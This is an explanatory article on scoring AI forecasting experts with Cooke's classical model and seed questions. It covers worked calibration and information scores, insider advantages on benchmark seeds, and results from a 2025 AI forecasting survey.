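# What AI calibration questions reward: matching question categories to the expertise of a panel

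## Seed questions, scores and weights

Expert elicitation is the practice of asking specialists for probabilities about quantities that nobody can yet measure, then combining their answers into one estimate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise it in 1975, and volcanologists, ecologists, public health researchers and investment banks have since adopted it. AI forecasters could use it to ask a panel, meaning a group of experts who answer the same questions, when AI systems will be able to do most economically valuable work, or how likely a certain kind of AI accident is. Target questions are questions like these, which the study exists to answer and whose answers nobody yet knows.

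That leaves the organisers with no way to mark the answers they care about, but they can mark the same experts on seed questions (also called calibration questions). A seed question is one whose true answer the organisers know or will soon learn, but the experts do not know. Organisers take seeds from the experts' own field because an expert's score on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, does not predict how well that expert answers questions in the field, as Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*.

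Even experts with professorships and long publication lists need testing, mainly because reputation is a poor substitute for measured performance. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another tracked experience and publication record but not performance. Performance also varies widely. Across 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, in fields other than AI, only 87 of 322 established experts scored above 0.05 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

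Seeds about AI come mainly in three categories. The examples here are illustrations, not questions from an actual panel.

- **Benchmark scores.** A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. ARC-AGI-2, for instance, is a set of abstract puzzles whose designers wanted to defeat memorisation. Organisers could have asked a panel in late 2025 for the best score as of 20 February 2026. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, put Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at roughly 85 percent on that date.
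- **Compute and hardware.** These seeds concern the machinery behind the models, for example how many arithmetic operations went into the largest training run that any company disclosed in a given year.
- **Prices and adoption.** These concern what AI costs and who uses it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, so organisers could have marked a launch-day panel's guesses before the winter was out.

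Someone who builds tests, someone who follows chip orders and someone who studies technology markets would presumably not find these questions equally easy. The seed mix, the share of seeds in each category, may therefore affect who appears to be a good expert. How it does so depends on how answers are scored.

### The statistical accuracy score

The best-known scoring method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues at Delft proposed in 1988. It is named after classical hypothesis testing, from which Cooke borrowed the central idea. For every question, seed or target, each expert states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 to a question about a benchmark score thinks the true score is equally likely to be above or below 50, with a 5 percent chance that it is below 40 and a 5 percent chance that it is above 60.

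The three numbers cut the range of possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into those intervals, over many questions, in the shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Once the true answers are in, the organisers count how many landed in each interval and divide by the number of seeds, M. This gives the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The gap between observed and expected shares is

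I(s,p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄),

which statisticians know as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. An empty interval contributes nothing to the sum. The gap is zero when the two sets of shares match, and it grows as they part.

Even an expert whose percentiles are correct will show some gap by luck. For such an expert, the statistic 2M·I(s,p) approaches a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom as the number of seeds grows (three, because the fourth share follows from the other three). The organisers compute the statistic for each expert and compare it with this distribution. The resulting p-value is the statistical accuracy score, which is the probability that an expert with correct percentiles would show a gap at least this large.

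Colson and Cooke illustrate the logic with a simpler calculation. An expert who states 90 percent ranges for ten questions should expect one true answer to fall outside its range. The chance that a well-calibrated expert would miss three or more is 0.07. It falls to 0.01 for four or more and 0.002 for five or more. The classical model works the same way but uses all four intervals, so it also detects when an expert's medians are consistently too high or too low.

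*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) includes a worked example of two experts with ten seed questions each, labelled A and B below. C and D are further cases calculated with the same formula.

| | Expected count | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 5th percentile to median | 4.5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Median to 95th percentile | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
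| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2M·I(s,p) | | 0.89 | 2.98 | 15.01 | 2.11 |
| Statistical accuracy score | | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.002 | 0.55 |

For A, each outer interval contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069 and each inner one 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047. The four terms sum to 0.044, which multiplied by 20 gives 0.89. A chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89 about 83 percent of the time. No expert can score higher with ten seeds, because a perfect match would require 0.5 true answers in each outer interval, so a score of 1 requires at least twenty seeds.

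Hanea and Nane built B by copying A's answers and changing only four medians, so that each of the four equals the true answer. This makes B the better forecaster in any ordinary sense, but its score is 0.39, less than half of A's. The score fell because the counting rule places an answer equal to the median in the interval below it, which moved two answers from the third interval to the second. The score measures how well the stated probabilities fit the pattern of outcomes, not how close the medians came to the truth. With ten seeds, this measure is coarse and the chi-square comparison is only approximate. Hanea and Nane therefore treat any score above roughly 0.05 as good and advise against reading much into differences above that line.

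Six of ten true answers fell outside C's ranges, which should have held nine. That is too many misses to plausibly attribute to luck. D has the opposite but milder fault of giving ranges so wide that no true answer fell outside them.

The chi-square comparison also requires the seeds to be independent of one another, which organisers seldom check. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examines seeds that share a common driver. If the driver surprises everyone, the true answers shift into the same intervals for the whole panel at once, and an expert with sound probabilities can get a very low score because of one shared anomaly. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score put up to 68 percent of well-calibrated experts below 0.05, where only 5 percent should be. Three real panels on political violence, terrorism and oil markets had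 18 to 21 seeds each. Calleo's main estimate is that these carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent seeds, though the figure varies with the assumptions about how the seeds depend on one another. In AI, one unexpectedly strong model could break five benchmark records in a month, and five seeds about those records would then carry little more information than one.

### Information, weights and the cut-off

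An expert could protect an accuracy score by giving wide ranges, at little use to anyone. The classical model therefore adds an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are. For each question the organisers take the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and, for a seed, the true answer, and extend it by 10 percent on each side. They spread the expert's probability evenly within each of the four intervals. The information score for that question is then

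p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

where r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of the whole range that the four intervals take up. An expert's overall score is the average over the seeds.

On a scale from 0 to 100, answers of 40, 50 and 60 get an information score of about 1.1, and the wider 30, 50 and 70 get 0.55. Answers that span a wide range can also score high if they concentrate probability in part of it. For example, 15, 17 and 75 also score about 1.1, because they put 45 percent of the probability between 15 and 17. Where the panel's answers span more than four orders of magnitude, as guesses about training compute might, Hanea and Nane advise a logarithmic scale. Information scores from different studies are not comparable, because the whole panel's answers help to set the range used for scoring.

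An expert's performance weight is proportional to the product of the two scores:

weight ∝ statistical accuracy score × information score, or zero if the accuracy score falls below a cut-off α.

The organisers scale the weights to sum to one and use them to average the experts' distributions for each target. Colson and Cooke report that, within a panel, information scores typically differ by a factor of about three and accuracy scores by several orders of magnitude. Accuracy therefore largely determines the weights, while information separates experts of similar accuracy. Cooke intended this, since it stops an overconfident expert from gaining influence by giving narrow ranges.

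The cut-off is optional in practice. With α at zero, everyone keeps some weight, however small. In the optimised version, the organisers try different cut-offs, score each resulting combination on the seeds as if it were one more expert, and keep the cut-off that scores best. According to Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, the theoretical reason for having a cut-off is that, over a large number of questions, it means experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they really believe. But it also concentrates the weight. In Calleo's simulated panels of eight, optimised weights went almost entirely to one or two experts and gained little or nothing over a simple average on new questions, whereas weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13 to 19 percent.

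Hanea and Nane say that the difference between A's 0.83 and B's 0.39 should not count as real, but the weight formula uses the numbers unchanged. If A and B had equal information scores and made up the whole panel, A would get 68 percent of the weight and B 32 percent. A cut-off anywhere between 0.39 and 0.83 would give B no weight.

A variant called item weights uses the information score for each question separately instead of the average. An expert who knows little about a question, such as a hardware analyst asked about subscription prices, can then reduce their own influence on it by giving a wide range. But the expert's accuracy score stays the same for every question, because it is calculated from all the seeds, whatever their category.

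The alternative is equal weights, a simple average of the experts' distributions, which needs no seeds. Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes that shows how far the two methods can diverge. Nine experts answered thirteen seeds about 2006 figures for fishing catches, wildlife watching and water costs, which US agencies published only later. The 41 targets included the same quantities in 2025, and what they would have been had ships never brought in foreign species. The experts' accuracy scores ranged from around a billionth to 0.45. The expert who scored 0.45 received 65 percent of the weight, and the other 35 percent went to one who scored only 0.10 but gave much narrower ranges. Their combination scored 0.93 on the seeds, against 0.04 for equal weights, whose 90 percent ranges were also a third wider on average. The median estimates for the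 targets were similar either way. The 0.93 overstates the method's accuracy, because the organisers had used the same thirteen seeds to choose the weights.

### The assumption underneath

The weighting method described above assumes that performance on the seeds predicts performance on the targets. If it doesn't, the weights favour people who are good at something else. Hanea and Nane list this among the model's main assumptions. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that no theorem shows performance weights to be better than equal weights, and they leave open whether differences between experts persist beyond the seeds.

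Direct evidence that performance on seeds predicts performance on targets is scarce, because people usually hold elicitations when they can't observe the targets. Of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens collected, Colson and Cooke count only two in which anyone later observed the targets, and none among the 33 newer ones. One of the rare checks came from a Dutch property investor. The seeds were office-rent indices for large cities, and the targets were rents on the firm's own buildings, which the researchers could look up a year later. Elsewhere, researchers have had to set some seeds aside, compute weights from the rest and test the result on the seeds they held back. Performance weights beat equal weights on this test in 26 of the 33 newer studies, which is decent evidence that the scores pick up more than luck. But the test shows only that skill carries over from seeds to other seeds,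 and doesn't directly measure whether it carries over to targets of a different kind.

Seed questions can also seem on topic but fail to test the relevant knowledge. In an early study of space debris, the organisers wanted to know about debris over the following decade, and their seeds asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. Cooke and Goossens report that the experts had no year-by-year knowledge of the particles. They assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random, so the experts could not use their expertise to answer the seeds.

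The assumption is most open to doubt for questions about AI. Sarma and colleagues note that someone may be well calibrated on a short, well-specified question, such as whether a model will pass 90 percent on a given benchmark by a given year, but poorly calibrated on when AI will reach human-level general intelligence. They also find no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers against superforecasters, people with a strong record in general forecasting but no special knowledge of AI. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), who use language models in place of human experts to estimate AI-related cybersecurity risks, face the same problem because their targets are mostly unobservable. They therefore test the models' judgments on related quantities that they can verify, and they call success on those a necessary condition for trusting the rest. Seed questions about AI should probably be treated the same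 way, with a terrible score as a reason to doubt an expert's view of the targets but a good score as insufficient reason to trust it.

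## What a good seed score shows about an expert

A good seed score is harder to interpret than a bad one, because an expert can earn it in at least four ways, some of which don't help in answering a question about 2030.

The simplest way to get a good seed score is to have the answers before others do. An employee of a testing company may have seen next week's benchmark results, and a cloud provider's sales staff may know next month's prices. Early access doesn't help with a target question about 2030, because nobody has that answer yet.

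Recall works similarly, except that the answer is public. Someone who remembers how many operations went into last year's largest disclosed training run can give a very narrow range around the number. The 2030 figure has to be forecast, but the remembered one is a useful starting point. A forecaster who is wrong about the current figure by a factor of ten will probably get the future one wrong too.

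An expert who does not already know the answer needs a sound way to estimate it. For training compute, this could mean multiplying the number of chips by each chip's speed, the running time and the share of capacity used. The same method works for 2030, though the expert must then forecast every input too.

Finally, an expert can know how wide their intervals should be. Someone with a mediocre estimate can still get a high accuracy score by giving a range wide enough to reflect its likely error. This skill matters a great deal for forecasts about 2030, because so much about that year is uncertain, but an expert who judges their uncertainty well over a month may not do so over several years.

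### Knowledge and interval width

Knowing a subject is largely separate from knowing how wide to make one's intervals. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, put 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. Everyone gave 90 percent intervals. Where the answer was a percentage, the experts' intervals were better centred on the truth but also narrower. These effects roughly cancelled out, and the experts' intervals contained the true answer 44 percent of the time, against 41 percent for the novices'. Where the answer was a quantity, such as the number of undergraduates, experts did slightly better, with 43 percent against 36. When the researchers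 asked other students to predict the results for the percentage questions, they expected the experts' intervals to contain the answer about 75 percent of the time.

In the classical model, much of these experts' extra knowledge would have raised their information scores, but their accuracy scores would have been very low. Expert C in the earlier example, whose ranges contained four of the ten true answers, had an accuracy score of 0.002.

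A better method of estimating doesn't seem to fix overconfidence. In the experiment reported in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, some participants used Fermi estimation, which means breaking an unknown quantity into parts that are easier to guess. Their 90 percent ranges contained the truth only about 30 to 35 percent of the time, much like the other participants' ranges.

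*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) gives a more formal way to separate the sources of accuracy. In its example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters state the probability of two heads.

- A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should say 0.25.
- A forecaster who learns the first toss should say 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. This variation reflects information.
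- A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and knows nothing else, will say 0.36. The excess over 0.25 is bias.
- A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also say 0.5 or 0, but these answers have no connection with the outcome. This variation is noise.

The informed forecaster and the noisy one give the same two answers equally often, so it takes many rounds with known outcomes to tell them apart.

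In these terms, early access and recall both provide information, while a sound method of estimating should also reduce bias and noise. Satopää and colleagues applied their model to four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training in probability, working in teams and picking out the most talented forecasters each improved the forecasts, mainly by reducing noise. This is mildly encouraging for seed questions, since a forecaster could plausibly bring a steadier way of working to a question about 2030.

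In the same tournaments, however, bias mattered more when an event was further off and information mattered more as it approached, according to slides from INSEAD (2023), a business school. If the same is true of AI questions, information will matter more for seeds that resolve within weeks than for a 2030 target. That is a large extrapolation, because the tournament questions had much shorter horizons.

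You can't tell from the overall score which component produced it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of a language model trained with different scoring rules as rewards. One version gained the most from reduced bias and another from better information, while two others became noisier, which reduced their gains. Organisers could hardly repeat this analysis for each panel member. Satopää and colleagues estimate the components for whole groups of forecasters answering yes-or-no questions, whereas a panel's organisers typically have about ten sets of percentiles per expert, though they do choose the seeds.

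### Types of seed question

Seeds differ in subject and in timing. A domain seed is on the same subject as the target questions, and an adjacent seed is on a nearby subject. The answer to a prediction seed appears after the experts respond, while the answer to a retrodiction seed already exists. The table below shows how Hanea and Nane rank the four combinations. The examples in brackets illustrate seeds for a target question about the best score on a coding benchmark in 2030.

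| | Prediction seed | Retrodiction seed |
|---|---|---|
| **Domain seed** | Most desirable (best score on the same benchmark next month) | Reasonably desirable (best score on the same benchmark a year ago) |
| **Adjacent seed** | Reasonably desirable (best score on a mathematics benchmark next month) | Last resort (best score on a mathematics benchmark a year ago) |

Colson (2016) ranks them in the same order in *How to conduct a classical model study*. Hanea and Nane say that most studies use the two reasonably desirable kinds.

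Domain seeds are preferable because researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects. Domain and adjacent seeds can be hard to tell apart. In Hanea and Nane's example, seeds about Salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces are domain seeds if the targets are about the same provinces, but arguably adjacent seeds if the targets are about the whole country. By that standard, a seed about one coding benchmark is probably adjacent to a target about how much programming AI will do in 2030.

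Hanea and Nane also want seeds to have exactly the same format as the targets. They cite two studies in which experts who were good at stating percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another.

Prediction seeds have the advantage that nobody can remember or look up the answers, because they aren't out yet. This also makes the study easier to run. When experts take part remotely, Hanea and Nane recommend that a facilitator join each of them on a video call for retrodiction seeds, but they see no need for this if all the seeds are predictions.

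Prediction seeds do not rule out early access to the answers, though, as one of Hanea and Nane's examples shows. Experts meet in November 2019 to estimate the percentage of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030. Their seeds are the percentages for 2015 to 2018, which the World Health Organization will publish in December. Those percentages are already settled by November, so anyone compiling the report could know them. TU Delft's *Questions of interest and calibration questions*, a page from a course on the classical model, likewise recommends official data that is not yet public. The people who collect such data are often the specialists organisers would most like on a panel.

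Organisers can block early access more fully by asking about something that hasn't happened yet, such as the score of a model still in training. Nobody can have seen the result, although the developer's staff may have a better idea of it than anyone else.

### An insider and a careful generalist

A thought experiment shows how much early access can be worth. A panel has ten seeds and two members, an insider who knows every answer and a generalist who knows none but estimates carefully and gives sensible ranges. The insider's intervals are a tenth as wide as the generalist's. The insider's medians fall slightly above the true answer on five seeds and slightly below it on the other five.

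| | Insider | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 1, 4, 4, 1 |
| Statistical accuracy score | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Information score | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Product of the two scores | 1.38 | 0.42 |
| Share of the weight | 77% | 23% |

The accuracy scores are those of experts D and A in the earlier example. Never missing lowers the insider's accuracy score somewhat, but the insider gains far more on information. Making the two inner intervals ten times narrower raises the logarithm for each by ln 10, or 2.3. Those intervals hold 90 percent of the probability, so the information score rises by 0.9 × 2.3, or about 2, minus a little because the outer intervals widen slightly. If the generalist's information score is 0.5, the insider's is about 2.5, and the insider gets about three quarters of the weight.

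Whether the insider deserves this depends on the targets. The insider was the right person to ask for the ten seed answers, and might well have seen the target results too if they were due next month. The case is much weaker for a target about 2030. The insider never had to estimate the seeds, so they provide no evidence about the insider's methods or sense of uncertainty. Ten seeds provide little evidence about the generalist either, but they at least tested the skills that the target requires. The insider may still be the better forecaster, since people close to a test often understand why scores on it rise, but the organisers couldn't learn that from the seeds.

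Item weights, which use a separate information score for each target, help only if the insider recognises the problem. If the insider gives a range for 2030 as wide as the generalist's, their information scores will be about equal, and the insider's share will fall to 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.83), or 40 percent. If the insider keeps giving ranges a tenth as wide, the share will stay at about three quarters. Such narrow ranges are a real danger, since the experts in the study by McKenzie and colleagues gave narrower ranges on the percentage questions in their own field and were still badly overconfident.

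The insider's weight also depends on how they write their knowledge down. If the insider gives the exact answer as the median every time, the counting rule that lowered expert B's score produces counts of 0, 10, 0, 0. The accuracy score drops to about 0.001, and the insider gets less than 1 percent of the weight. With the same knowledge, an insider who understood the scoring could miss on purpose, once on each side, to match the generalist's score of 0.83 and get 83 percent of the weight.

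### When recall is a fair sign of expertise

Hanea and Nane write that answering seed questions "should certainly not be a memory test about factual knowledge alone". They want experts to weigh several uncertainties together, as they would have to for the target questions. A memory test covers only domain knowledge. Judging uncertain quantities also takes the ability to adapt and communicate that knowledge, according to a review by Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*.

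The word "alone" rightly leaves some room for recall. Recall seems a fair sign of expertise when specialists use the figure in their own reasoning and pick it up through their work. A hardware analyst who has no idea how many operations the largest training runs take would be a poor choice to forecast the 2030 figure. Recall is a much weaker sign when a specialist would normally look the number up, or when anyone could learn it the night before. Few people who build benchmarks could say what the third-best model scored last March, and their forecasts shouldn't get less weight because they forgot it.

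Even fair recall questions can hide an expert's overconfidence on harder ones. Suppose an expert remembers the answers to six of ten seeds and gives narrow ranges around them, with three answers just below the median and three just above. The expert has to estimate the other four, and two of the true answers fall outside the ranges, one on each side. The combined counts are 1, 4, 4, 1, which give the maximum score of 0.83. Yet the expert's 90 percent ranges missed the true answer on half of the only questions that resembled a target. Organisers could catch this by asking experts to mark the answers they already know and looking at the rest separately, though four seeds would be too few to score.

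A better solution is to write retrodiction seeds that experts cannot answer from memory. Colson tells organisers to avoid anything "google-able" and gives examples from a study of breastfeeding and children's cognitive development. In one, experts learn that mothers in a long-running US survey stopped breastfeeding after 9.12 weeks on average, and then estimate the average for the survey's 1,583 breastfed only children. Experts are unlikely to have seen that number, but they can estimate it from the overall average and what they know about first-time mothers and family size. For an AI panel, organisers could provide a model's overall score on a benchmark and ask for its score on the longest tasks, if nobody has published that separately. Experts could then use what they remember only as a starting point, unless they had access to the task-by-task results.

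## Benchmark questions and evaluation insiders

Benchmark scores are probably the seed category most exposed to inside knowledge. A laboratory normally tests a new model before announcing it, and outside testers sometimes get early access, so at any time a few people know scores that everyone else has to guess. These people, and those who build or run the tests, are evaluation insiders. Benchmark seeds could favour them much as the ten seeds in the earlier thought experiment favoured its insider, and could also reward them for knowing a particular test's quirks.

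No published study seems to score evaluation insiders and other forecasters on the same questions. The closest is a public survey from the end of 2024 that asked about five benchmarks. While it was still open, a laboratory announced a score on one of them that was higher than most respondents had expected for a year later.

### The AI 2025 survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports a survey that collected predictions for 31 December 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. All questions were optional. Most respondents came through social media and a newsletter, so they already followed AI.

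They were also fairly junior. According to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, 73 percent had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The published results group respondents by experience, expected timelines and views on risk, but not by employer, so readers cannot pick out the laboratory staff.

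Respondents could add an 80 percent interval to each numerical forecast. The last column below gives the share of these intervals that contained the outcome.

| Question | Level at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
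| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

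On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code, and 1 matches that of a human expert's solution. The other rows, except the last two, show the percentage of tasks solved.

Across the five benchmarks, 81 percent of the intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly as they should have. For revenue and public concern together, the figure was 65 percent. It is tempting to conclude that these people were well calibrated about benchmarks and overconfident about everything else, and there may be something in that. But each row contains only one outcome, which everybody's interval either caught or missed. If all the respondents had given the same interval, every row would show either 100 percent or zero. The survey therefore has five benchmark results and two others, however many people answered. (The OSWorld figure is also a little uncertain, because Epoch AI raised the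 outcome from 66.3 to 72.6 percent after publishing and may have calculated the share from the lower number.)

Problems with the question's wording and the starting figure still don't seem to explain most of the revenue miss. The question asked for annualised revenue, meaning one month's revenue times twelve, and some respondents may have thought it meant the year's total. Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much. Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecast, nine clearly had annualised revenue in mind and only two the full year. The starting figure was also out of date, since it included OpenAI's revenue from August. Epoch AI now puts the true level at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling from $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, so a better starting figure would have closed only about a fifth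 of the gap.

The respondents, however, overestimated public concern about AI. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and the respondents predicted what share would name AI. Some predicted more than 5 percent because they expected job losses and worries about AI safety to draw public attention. Epoch AI suspects that many others just chose a round number like 1 or 2 percent.

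This group would have looked much better with seeds from only the first five rows than with seeds from the last two.

### What insiders know

The forecasts that went wrong give some idea of what an insider would have known.

The Cybench question gave respondents the wrong starting point. The organisers told them that the best score so far was 35 percent, but the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1 model. Binksmith and colleagues did not know about this result while the survey was running. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45 percent would have given 72 percent and halved the error. Anyone who had worked on the institute's tests would have started from 45 percent.

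Insiders also know how testers produced a score, which can affect the result as much as the model does. The best RE-Bench result at the end of 2024 came from letting Claude 3.5 Sonnet make 128 separate half-hour attempts at each task and keeping the best one. OpenAI reported 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified for its o3 model, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count it because it was the best of five attempts and their question allowed only one. Epoch AI's later summary nevertheless lists 71.7 percent as the level after o3. Forecasters who have never run the test can hardly be sure which score is the starting point if the people resolving and analysing the question can differ over it.

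Each RE-Bench task has an estimated ceiling on its score. The average of the seven ceilings is 1.82, yet some respondents forecast more than that. The survey's background notes gave the ceilings, but a person who runs the benchmark doesn't need to look them up.

Flawed test items lower the ceiling further. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5 to 10 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems are faulty, and reports that all the models it had run on the benchmark had together solved 87 percent of the problems. The median forecast of 88 percent thus implied that a single model would solve more problems than all of those combined. Epoch AI doesn't think faulty problems explain why the best score stopped near 81 percent, so an insider who knew about them might still have guessed too high, though by less. OSWorld's maintainers keep changing the benchmark. A July 2025 update altered most of the tasks, and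 about a tenth of them depend on live websites. Whoever was planning the update knew more about the December score than the forecasters did, or at least knew that old scores would be a poor guide to it.

Finally, a score counts only if somebody reports it. Many respondents expected laboratories to withhold high Cybench scores, because skill at hacking competitions suggests skill at real attacks and would attract scrutiny. This is one reason their forecasts were too low. Staff at a laboratory would have had a much better idea of its publication plans.

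The survey's four questions about OpenAI's own risk ratings depended even more on decisions inside one company. OpenAI rated its models for dangerous capabilities on a scale from low to critical, and respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise. The medians were 60 percent for cybersecurity and 65 percent for model autonomy, and both ratings did rise. The median for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was only 30 percent. After OpenAI replaced the rating system in April 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question about these risks unresolved, though Epoch AI eventually counted it as a yes. The new system dropped the persuasion category, where the median was 40 percent. Someone drafting that system could have foreseen this without learning anything about how persuasive AI models were.

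Understanding ceilings and test conditions is real expertise, unlike knowing a score or a publication plan in advance, and some of that expertise should carry over to tests that don't exist yet.

### The o3 announcement

OpenAI announced o3 in late December 2024, about three weeks after the survey opened. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2 percent to about 24 percent. This makes the survey a rough natural experiment in access to information, because only some respondents knew the result when they answered.

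The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30 percentage points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. (Epoch AI gives both errors as plain percentages, but they must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's 24 percent had already passed the earlier group's median.) The outcome was 40.7 percent, so the two medians were roughly 11 and 51 percent. The overall median of 40 was close to the outcome because it combined a group that was far too low with a larger one that was somewhat too high. If the survey had closed before Christmas, the FrontierMath forecasts would have been by far the least accurate of those on its benchmark questions.

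The late respondents also seem to have gained an advantage in the overall ranking. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project's staff, came 8th among the 138 people who answered before the announcement but 41st among all 413. So 33 of the top 41 had answered afterwards, or 80 percent, compared with 67 percent of everyone ranked. The difference is modest, and late respondents may differ from early ones in other ways, but it is in the direction one would expect if answering late helped.

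The advantage here came from public news, which OpenAI's staff could have known sooner. The company had commissioned FrontierMath from Epoch AI, had the problems and solutions for all but 50 questions, and ran the o3 test itself. Anyone there who saw the result before the announcement could have beaten nearly every other respondent on this question without using any judgment.

The effect could be much larger on a panel's seeds, which have shorter deadlines. Suppose the organisers ask ten questions in early December 2024 about the best scores on various benchmarks at the end of the month. Without o3, a careful forecaster who hadn't seen its results would have had 1, 4, 4 and 1 answers in the four intervals, which gives the top accuracy score for ten seeds, 0.83. But o3 moves two of the answers from just above the forecaster's median to beyond the 95th percentile. The counts become 1, 4, 2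 and 3, and the accuracy score falls to about 0.05. A colleague who had seen the o3 results but was otherwise no better still scores 0.83. If their information scores are equal, the colleague gets about 95 percent of their combined weight.

This calculation is hypothetical, though the size of the jump is real. The survey shows how quickly such an advantage fades. People who knew o3's score still missed the FrontierMath result a year later by about 10 points, because they expected progress to continue at a similar pace. They did better than the earlier group, but by much less than they would have on a question about December 2024.

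### Forecasting without access

The survey also contains evidence against the claim that benchmark seeds favour insiders. Outside FrontierMath, a crowd of mostly junior outsiders came very close on RE-Bench and within 13 points on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, using public information that the organisers had largely collected for them. The RE-Bench result is slightly uncertain because the final score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that other models might have scored higher if tested. The crowd did worst on Cybench, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to respondents relying on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. They might have forecast better by extending a simple line through the public scores.

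Knowing a test well can even mislead a forecaster. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, and the Epoch AI writer who reviewed the survey had predicted in May 2025 that the best score on it would clearly exceed 50 percent by the end of the year. The writer thought 75 percent was also a reasonable forecast. The writer knew that about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, and expected models to solve most of both soon. But a problem's level turned out to be a poor guide to whether models could solve it, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without doing the full mathematics. The writer also blames a tendency to read too much into o3. The survey's respondents mostly knew the test from a short description, and their median forecast was 40 percent.

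People who follow AI professionally also had uneven results within the benchmark category. The AI Futures Project reports that its staff did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most respondents expected. But Jonas Vollmer, who came 10th overall, did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench. All three had predicted faster progress on those benchmarks than occurred. They are forecasters rather than evaluation insiders, but if expecting fast progress helps on one benchmark and hurts on another, scores on a handful of benchmark seeds may depend more on which tests the organisers picked than on forecasting skill.

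*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of practitioners' judgment. Wen and colleagues showed 25 researchers in natural language processing, the field that language models came from, pairs of research ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers judged which idea in each pair had performed better on a set of benchmarks, spending about nine minutes per pair. Five researchers were assigned to each of five topics, and two thirds of the 25 had published on their assigned topic. Wen and colleagues excluded the three answers from people who had already read about both ideas.

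A majority vote of the five researchers picked the better idea in 48.9 percent of the 45 pairs, which is about chance. Individual answers matched the majority 75 percent of the time, so the researchers seem to have shared intuitions that didn't help on these pairs. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raises accuracy to 60 percent, but that figure is inflated because Wen and colleagues picked the best researchers by their answers to these same pairs.

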